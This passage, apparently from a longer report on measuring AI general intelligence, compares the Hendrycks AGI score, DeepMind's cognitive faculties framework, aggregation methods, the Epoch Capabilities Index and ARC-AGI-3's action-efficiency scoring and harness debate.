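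The abilities also overlap, as the paper acknowledges. Following a film takes hearing, sight and working memory, so a system that can't process images loses points under several abilities. At least 30 of the 100 points depend on images, video or sound: the 20 for visual and auditory processing, eight for working memory and two for induction. A graduate who has been blind from birth could not score near 100%, although nobody would doubt this person's general intelligence.

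The 57% score is also old, since it describes a system from August 2025. (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which combines the ten scores differently, quotes 58% for the same model.) In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a total for a model released in 2026. Anyone may do the grading, so anyone willing to work through the tasks could produce a newer total.

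### A forecast of the remaining points

Khoja and Hiscott estimate how hard it will be to fix each of the abilities in which GPT-5 lost points. They distinguish ordinary research and engineering from "standard breakthroughs", such as the first models that reasoned at length before answering, and from rarer changes that reshape the whole field. They think ordinary work will be enough for everything except memory storage, which they expect to need a standard breakthrough. Khoja, speaking only for himself and not his co-authors, gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

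Much of the case for ordinary work depends on the claim that poor perception causes many of the missing points. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a Raven's-style test when they read a description of each puzzle than when they saw the image. When an engineer enlarged a set of grid puzzles without changing their logic, the models of the time did much worse, though people would hardly notice the difference. If perception is the problem, better vision would also raise the scores for reasoning and working memory. This is plausible, but it doesn't help with IntPhys 2, where the systems had made almost no progress.

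On some tests, the trend fits the forecast. On MindCube, which tests memory of where things are in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7% fifteen months later. A straight line through those scores would reach the 90% pass mark around the middle of 2027. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, though, and progress could slow near the top of the scale.

Both models scored zero on memory storage, so there is no trend to extend. A system that earns nothing for storage can't score above 90%, and even one that is perfect at everything else needs more than half of the ten storage points to pass 95%. Khoja's dates are therefore mostly a prediction of when someone will solve long-term memory. The argument for them is that leading companies are working on the problem and already have ideas about it, which is a better reason for optimism than for choosing a particular year.

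### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also arrive at ten abilities, but they draw on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. Eight of the abilities are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several abilities.

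| Ability | In the AGI score | In the DeepMind framework |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A tenth of the total | Outside the ten faculties |
| Attention | No score of its own | A faculty |
| Metacognition | Mainly the four points for avoiding hallucinations | A faculty, which includes judging one's own confidence and noticing errors |
| Learning | Mostly storage over days, plus one point for adapting to a hidden rule | A faculty with six kinds of learning |
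| Social ability | Two points for understanding other minds, and parts of other tasks | A faculty, which includes cooperation and negotiation |
| Mathematics | A tenth of the total | Part of reasoning and of problem solving |
| Making images | Three points | An example of something AI can do and people can't |
| Movement | One point for using a mouse pointer | Part of generation, which includes control of a body or robot |

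Some of these differences would change how capable a model appears. GPT-5 earned just over half of its 57 points for general knowledge, literacy and mathematics. The DeepMind framework treats world knowledge as part of memory, divides reading and writing between perception and generation, and has no separate faculty for mathematics. A model that is good at school subjects and poor at most other things would probably appear less capable under this framework, even if it gave the same answers.

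Burnell and colleagues leave speed out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they would still record it on every task. They also exclude creativity, which they find hard to judge objectively, and *propensities*, such as how willing a system is to take risks. The AGI score includes up to three points for quickly producing many ideas, phrasings or solutions, which is one part of creativity. But it has no task for *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on the way home. That omission is odd for a framework in which memory is considered the main bottleneck.

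They are also less strict about senses and mechanisms. They think a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so the blind graduate is less of a problem for them. They would judge memory by how much a system keeps, for how long and how accurately, however it is stored. A store of notes built into the product would count, so a model with no points for storage in the AGI score could still do fairly well on memory by their standard.

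### From a framework to a profile

The DeepMind paper sets out a three-stage protocol. Evaluators first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and finally plot where the system falls among those people on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues say that each faculty needs some tasks that isolate it, so that evaluators can tell what caused a failure. The questions should be private, to prevent contamination, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people. They should also come in several formats, because a system may be good or bad at multiple choice for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Evaluators should also report how uncertain each result is, since a system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

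The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no total score. Leaving out the total prevents readers from mistaking strength in one faculty for competence in all of them, a risk that Hendrycks and colleagues also see in their own total score. But each percentile still combines results from many tasks. The simplest method is to pool the results within a faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest that *item response theory*, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, might work better. With either method, someone must decide which tasks measure memory, for example, and how much weight each task gets.

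DeepMind's researchers criticise earlier attempts, including the AGI score, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The second criticism is fair, because the AGI score has totals for real models but not for any person. DeepMind's framework would measure people properly, but a full set of human baselines is expensive, and the paper doesn't contain one. The framework hasn't yet scored a real model either, and the paper's three example profiles are of hypothetical systems.

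Google tried to fill part of the gap with a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited the public to design tests for the five faculties that had the fewest good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and offered $200,000 in prizes. According to one entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the motive was that existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data. That entrant submitted an "Optimizer Benchmark" for executive functions.

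Google planned to announce the results on 1 June 2026, but neither the winning tests nor a profile of any real system is easy to find. Even good winning tests would only provide material for the protocol's first stage. Someone would still have to give them to a large, representative sample of adults.

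## Can the gap be given as one number?

Hendrycks and colleagues add ten scores into one total, while Burnell and colleagues would publish ten percentiles separately. Anyone who wants a single number has to work out how to combine unequal abilities and whether equal steps in the score are equal steps in ability. Both problems come up whenever someone says that a model is "57% of the way" to AGI.

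### How far a strength may offset a weakness

GPT-5's ten scores in the Hendrycks battery are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. The zero is for long-term memory storage. The ordinary average of the ten scores, the *arithmetic mean*, is 57%.

*Compensability* is how much a measure lets strengths offset weaknesses. In the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one score makes up for a point lost on another. The *geometric mean*, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, is stricter. Doubling one score still makes up for halving another, but a single zero makes the whole mean zero however high the other scores are, as happens with GPT-5.

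Both belong to a family called *generalised means*:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, and the exponent *p* sets the compensability, with a lower *p* making the weakest scores count more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but its values approach the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Two hypothetical systems, each with two abilities, show the effect of changing *p*.

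| Exponent | Name of the mean | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric | 50 | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 50 | 18 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 50 | 10 |

Suppose a developer raised GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0 to 10 out of 100, which is still poor, and changed nothing else. The arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 58, and the geometric mean from 0 to about 49. Most of the increase in the geometric mean would come from the first point, since a storage score of 1 would already raise it to 39.

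The right mean depends on what the total is for. If a system receives ten unrelated kinds of request in equal numbers, and each score is its chance of success on one kind, the arithmetic mean is the share of requests it handles. If every project needs all ten abilities and fails when any one of them fails, the chance of success is the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The geometric mean suits this second case because it ranks systems in the same order as that product, but most real work falls between the two cases.

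In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati argues for the stricter end. He says that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest component often limits an engineered system. He concludes that a system that fails completely in long-term memory or perception can't count as general, whatever its average score.

This is convincing for memory but not for perception, since a graduate blind from birth would have a geometric mean close to zero. Some abilities are harder to do without than others, but a single exponent treats them all alike.

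### The coherence-based measure

Fourati calculates M(*p*) for exponents from −1 to 1, rather than choosing one, and plots the results as a curve. The final score is the curve's average height, which is the area under it divided by its width. The curve is flat for a system with equal scores and drops steeply as *p* falls for an uneven one.

Fourati scores GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24% by this measure. GPT-5's curve falls from 58 (the total he uses) at *p* = 1 to 50 at 0.5, 16 at 0, and roughly zero at −0.5 and −1. The value at *p* = 0, the geometric mean, is 16 because he replaces each zero with one millionth so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero.

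The same method gives 23% for the ten scores listed above if the floor is a millionth of full marks. Small changes to the method greatly alter this figure.

| Change to the method | Coherence-based score for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Exponents from 0 to 1 only | 45% |
| Exponents from −3 to 1 | 12% |
| Zeros replaced by 1 out of 100 | 36% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged into one ability with double weight | 49% |

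The range matters so much because GPT-5's curve is close to zero for negative exponents, so widening the range on that side adds width but hardly any area. Fourati goes below 1 because the arithmetic mean can hide a complete failure, and stops at −1 because means with lower exponents respond to little except the lowest score. These are good reasons to use a mixture of exponents, but they don't favour −1 over −0.5 or −2 as the lower limit.

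He describes the floor as a minimal detectable competence, but no test in the battery could detect a millionth of an ability. The smallest score above zero is one point out of ten. Even a floor of 1 out of 100 therefore assumes more precision than the tests have, and using it raises the result by more than half.

The choice of abilities has the largest effect. Storage scores 0 and retrieval scores 40. Merging them into one ability that scores 20 and counts twice leaves the arithmetic mean at 57, but it doubles the coherence-based score by removing the zero. Splitting abilities lowers the coherence-based score. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19, because the model scored zero on adapting to a hidden rule, a component worth one point in the whole battery. An equally reasonable list of abilities can give a figure much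 higher than 24%, so Fourati is wrong to conclude from this result that 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence.

Fourati also applies the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%. GPT-5.1, an update of GPT-5, has an arithmetic mean of 58% on these benchmarks, the same mean he uses for GPT-5 on the ten abilities. But its coherence-based score works out at about 37%, compared with GPT-5's 24%, partly because none of the benchmarks tests long-term memory, so no score is zero. Fourati warns that a total describes only what its tests cover.

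As evidence that his measure is better, he points out that 24% is close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. This is weak support because almost any total would be close to the score on some benchmark. Among the 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored 1% on one competition mathematics benchmark and 94% on another.

The curve is more useful than the area under it because it distinguishes a system that is moderately good at everything from one with the same average but a serious weakness, without anyone having to pick an exponent.

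### Whether equal steps are equal

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, like places in a race, where the runner in second may have finished a metre or a lap behind the winner. On an *interval scale*, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured, so a rise from 10 °C to 15 °C is the same change in temperature as a rise from 15 °C to 20 °C. The claim that a model has covered half the distance to human level requires at least an interval scale. The claim that it is twice as capable as another model also requires a true zero, which the Celsius scale lacks.

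A benchmark score is an exact count of correct answers, but equal differences in score don't necessarily reflect equal differences in ability. Suppose system A can solve only easy problems, system B can also solve medium ones, and system C can solve all of them. Two invented tests of 100 problems each give these results.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 easy, 20 medium, 10 hard | 70 | 90 | 100 |
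| 10 easy, 20 medium, 70 hard | 10 | 30 | 100 |

If a company released A, B and C a year apart, progress would seem to slow on the first test and speed up on the second, even though the systems and their order are the same.

This is the *y-axis* argument, named after the vertical axis on which charts of AI progress plot scores. It is easy to read a chart's slope as the pace of progress and the space between the latest score and the top as the distance left. If a point doesn't represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the axis, both readings partly depend on which questions the test's designers chose. Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because designers tend to write questions that current models can almost solve, so the mix of questions changes as the models do.

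Unequal steps can even change which system has the higher average. Suppose one system scores 80 and 20 on two abilities, and another scores 48 on both. The first has the higher average, 50 to 48. Taking the square root of each score and multiplying by ten keeps 0 at 0, 100 at 100, and every score in the same order, but the first system now averages 67 and the second 69. Neither ranking is more correct unless there is a reason to prefer one scale.

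The geometric mean has an even stricter requirement, because it needs a true zero, a score that means no ability at all. A zero in the Hendrycks battery may mean only that a system fell short of a pass mark, as GPT-5 did in visual reasoning. In that case, the geometric mean exaggerates the weakness.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most developed attempt at a common scale is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks by Epoch's June 2026 count. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind. It is designed to compare models that have never taken the same test. This problem is common because benchmarks often become *saturated* within a few years, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate models.

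The index is a form of item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues also suggest using. Epoch AI gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks that Epoch places at the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. As a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21.

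A simplified example shows how overlapping results link the tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B ten points above A. On the second, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C ten points above B. C is therefore 20 points above A, although A and C took no test in common. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives each value a better-justified range of uncertainty.

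Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and its values are not percentages. In Epoch's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of 142 scored 78% on one mathematics benchmark and 19% on a harder one.

Soon after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's new Gemini 4 Argon, and Claude Opus 5.5 tied with Astra for first. Epoch recalculates every value together as results come in, so Fable's could have risen without new scores of its own or any improvement in the model.

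There is decent evidence that one number can summarise how models compare. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation is almost as high between different categories of benchmark (0.68) as within them (0.79). Some of the agreement may come from shared answer formats, as Desai and colleagues found, but models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

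The evidence that equal steps on the index represent equal gains is weaker. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The equal spacing comes from the formula, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If the shape of the curve could vary between benchmarks, the scores would determine little more than the models' order.

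Epoch also interprets a steeper slope over time as faster progress. The index started to rise faster in 2024, when the first models that reasoned at length appeared. But many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks these models are best at, appeared at around the same time. It is therefore hard to tell from the index whether the models improved faster or the tests shifted towards their strengths.

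Even on a perfectly uniform scale, equal steps might not represent equal gains in the quantity that people care about. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. At that rate, a rise of 20 points multiplies the length by 16. If a model at 130 could do one-hour tasks, a model at 150 could do 16-hour tasks and a model at 170 could do 256-hour tasks. The second 20-point step adds 16 times as many hours as the first.

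### Placing people on the scale

A rise from 150 to 166 on the index doesn't show how far AI systems are from human level, because Epoch's data include no people. To measure that distance, people would have to take the same benchmarks and be scored with the same formula.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* was a first attempt to give the gap as one number. The lab warned that reaching "Domain Expert level" meant only matching the accuracy of experts working under time limits on closed-ended questions.

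The lab's second attempt, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), explains why a single scale doesn't suit this comparison. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse. But Epoch's formula predicts that a model with a higher capability than a person will score higher on every benchmark, so it can't put the person ahead on puzzles and behind on science. To fit people on a single axis, the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removes much of the evidence of where AI is behind.

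They then described every model and every group of people using four abilities instead of one. Benchmarks depend on all four, in proportions that differ from one benchmark to another. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Typical tests | The best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
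| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science questions, hard mathematics | Probably above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Untested |

By this estimate, AI systems are ahead of humans in some abilities and behind in others, so a single figure for the gap would mostly reflect how one weighted the abilities. In science, the best model scored 94.6% on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with 81.2% for experts in the relevant field, but the researchers think such tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

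The estimate is fragile. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the researchers could arrive at a single set of abilities only after adding two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and expected each new model in a family to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

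In the version of the four-ability model that the researchers kept, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another within a benchmark. They also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation failed to converge, and a mixed version made worse predictions. These results mildly support some compensation within individual tests, but they provide little evidence on whether skill in mathematics can make up for a lack of memory over weeks of work.

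### When one number is enough

Some comparisons don't depend on which mean is used. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the Hendrycks battery, so it ranks at least as high under any generalised mean, even if the scores are rescaled in a way that preserves their order. "GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4" is therefore a much safer claim than "GPT-5 is 30 points ahead". The ranking of GPT-5 against a typical adult can depend on the mean and the scaling, because each is better than the other at something important.

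An index can also show how the ranking of models changes over time. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Leads have therefore become shorter, however much capability an index point represents. This finding does depend on the index ranking the models correctly, so near-ties need careful interpretation.

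A profile should replace the total when someone is choosing a system for particular work. Lee gives Astra a value of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, while Fable 5.1 has 167 for software. Astra has the higher overall value, so a software company that chose by that value would have picked the model that did worse on software benchmarks.

A profile is also better when one ability is close to zero or when the comparison is with people. Fourati proposes a new total but says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and wants developers to publish the ordinary average alongside his measure. Publishing the ten scores as well would take them no extra work, and would let anyone who disagrees with the weights, the exponent or the treatment of zeros calculate a different total.

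## Can the system learn a new task as efficiently as a person?

Test batteries and capability indices measure what a system can already do, regardless of how much practice it needed. A system that needed a million practice problems can earn the same score as one that needed ten. To measure how efficiently a system learns, researchers need a definition of intelligence that accounts for the amount of practice, and tasks that the system hasn't practised.

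### Two formal definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They express it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1.
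- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.116. An agent that earned 0.5 and 0.9 would score about 0.091, although its unweighted average is higher.

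Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure finds the shortest program. K also depends on the programming language, so a change of language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Learning quickly does help an agent's score, since an agent that is slow to work out an environment usually collects less reward there. But the score doesn't depend on where the agent's competence came from, so an agent whose programmers had built in the right moves for thousands of environments could score as well as one that worked them out itself.

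François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone can't be the measure, because developers can buy as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. A chess program can beat every living person and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defines intelligence instead as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, how much skill a learner gains on new tasks for given prior knowledge and experience. In simplified form, his formula is

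intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- ω is the value placed on reaching a required level of skill at the task.
- C is a curriculum, the examples or interactions from which the system learns, and p(C) is its probability. Only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill count.
- GD is *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the task's solution that a learner wouldn't get by finding the simplest rule that fits its training examples.
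- P stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system had at the start.
- E stands for *experience*, the relevant new information that the system took in while learning.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.6. The first has prior knowledge (P) of 0.1 and experience (E) of 0.2, so its efficiency, GD / (P + E), is 2. The second has prior knowledge of 0.4 and experience of 0.8, so its efficiency is 0.5, a quarter of the first learner's.

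These terms also rely on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. A benchmark can only approximate them, by choosing tasks that need little prior knowledge, giving every test-taker the same small amount of experience, and using test items unlike any they have practised.

### Grid puzzles

Chollet published his definition together with a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC-AGI series. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

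In an invented example, the first input has three grey rectangular outlines on a black background. The output is the same, except that the largest rectangle now has a red interior and the others have blue ones. The largest is also on the left, so the rule could be about size or position. In the next pair, the largest is on the right and still turns red, which rules out position. The test grid has seven outlines of new sizes, so the test-taker can't copy a memorised example and has to work out the whole output correctly.

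ARC-AGI puzzles require only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the idea that objects hold together or that a shape has an inside. This is meant to keep priors low and similar for everyone. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits experience, and has its own rule, which keeps generalisation difficulty high. The control on priors is the weakest of the three because the designers can't observe how much a model learned about such puzzles in training.

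ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, people spend an average of about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and about 30 on one from the original set. ARC Prize tested more than 400 untrained people on the second version. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, but the average person solved 60%.

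### An environment without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo moves and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

One environment, cd82, has a target pattern in the top left corner and a container of paint. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives its hidden rules. One key rotates the container, and another applies the paint. After a few tries, a player may notice that the container's orientation decides which side gets the new colour. The player still has to guess that the aim is to reproduce the target pattern, and then plan a sequence of moves to do it. Later levels of an environment require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

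This format tests more aspects of learning than the grid puzzles did. A grid puzzle provides the examples, but a player of cd82 has to choose which experiments to run and decide what would count as success.

### Counting actions

ARC Prize measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. Before the release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, expressed the hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. For each level that an AI completes,

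level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. To set *h*, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one (the third of four or five). Later levels have more weight. Here is an invented environment with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
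| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 3.03 out of a possible 15, so the AI gets 20% for the environment. The benchmark score is the average over all environments. An AI that beats the human baseline on one level can earn a small bonus, which makes up for slower play on another level. However, no environment score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

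The score squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the AI's, so an AI that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. ARC Prize chose the square to penalise blind trial and error. The choice is reasonable, but it means a score of 25% doesn't represent a quarter of human learning ability.

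Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model that reasons for an hour before pressing a key gets the same score as if it had pressed the key at once. The paper lists time, computing power, data and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, then uses the action count to stand for all of them. The count is a good measure of how much experience a system needs, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the system thinks.

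### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. It paid each person $115 to $140, plus $5 for every environment they solved. Participants got one attempt at each environment and were prompted to stop after about 20 minutes. The paper reports 486 participants, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458.

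About ten people tried each candidate environment, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. This rule guarantees that people can solve 100% of the environments, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. In the published results for the 25 public environments, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one environment solved it, eight of 11 solved another, cd82, and only two of 14 solved the one that was hardest for people. ARC Prize scores models on the private environments, which are harder than the public ones.

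The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so a score of 100% represents a person who never gets stuck and is always about as quick as the typical person who succeeds. Few participants could have matched this. A commenter, momom2, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The complaint is right about the baseline, but the term is too harsh because ARC Prize published its selection rule and its data.

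OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public environments. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is consistent with the 42% success rate. Some testers may have failed because they lacked motivation more than ability, since a person paid per solved environment has a reason to abandon a hard one and try the next. ARC Prize excluded the most obvious of these sessions.

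### The scores

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, above the human average of 60%.

ARC-AGI-3 followed the same pattern much faster. These are ARC Prize's scores with two harnesses around the model. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations.

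| Date of result | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

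The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. If the average person scores about 48%, GPT-6 Astra had already scored higher than that under the stricter harness and on harder environments.

ARC Prize also runs competitions in which teams submit open-source systems. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the 2026 score and says the system had no internet access. On ARC-AGI-3, the best entry scored 72.56%.

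The steep rise in scores has at least three possible explanations: models now learn new tasks about as well as people do, developers trained them for this kind of test, or better harnesses supplied part of the ability. Each implies a different reason for the low early scores.

### Why the early scores were so low

The first level of each environment is an easy tutorial. In an environment with five levels, a model that completed only the tutorial, using as many actions as the baseline, would score 6.7%. The best model of March 2026 averaged 0.50%, so it usually failed the tutorials or took far more actions than people did.

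ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings. The most common problem was that a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out why it mattered. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never connected the two facts, and it scored zero.

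The models also mistook the environments for familiar games. GPT-5.5 treated one about matching key combinations as Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, and wasted moves testing ideas from that game. In another environment, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required the real rules, which involved pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept its theory and got no further.

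Under Chollet's definition, all of these would count as failures to turn experience into skill, but OpenAI's own tests suggest that the harness caused some of them. When its engineers examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July 2026, they found that the official harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but deleted its private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which would happen after about 40 frames at 4,096 characters each.

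A person who forgot every thought between moves would also struggle to learn from winning a level. Forgetting could explain why a model finds the right rule and later stops following it, as Opus 4.7 did in an environment where it identified a new rule only at step 227. It is a worse explanation for the failure in cd82, where the model had seen both clues within six steps, or for mistaking an unfamiliar game for Breakout.

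### The harness dispute

OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The second, called *compaction*, summarised a long history when space ran out, whereas the official harness deleted the start of it. On the public environments, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that these settings are the fair ones because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

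In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize found that the harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% under the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter runs were also faster and cheaper.

The foundation keeps the Standard harness because it tests every developer's model under the same conditions, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should succeed under them. The harness lets a model write notes to itself. Astra used these notes well, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects and its planned moves, so its Standard score partly measures how well it takes notes.

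Some harnesses give much more help than others. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public environments. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment, but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize reasonably concludes that such a harness can contain its designers' understanding of particular games. This objection doesn't apply to a setting that preserves the model's own reasoning, because that setting contains no knowledge of any game.

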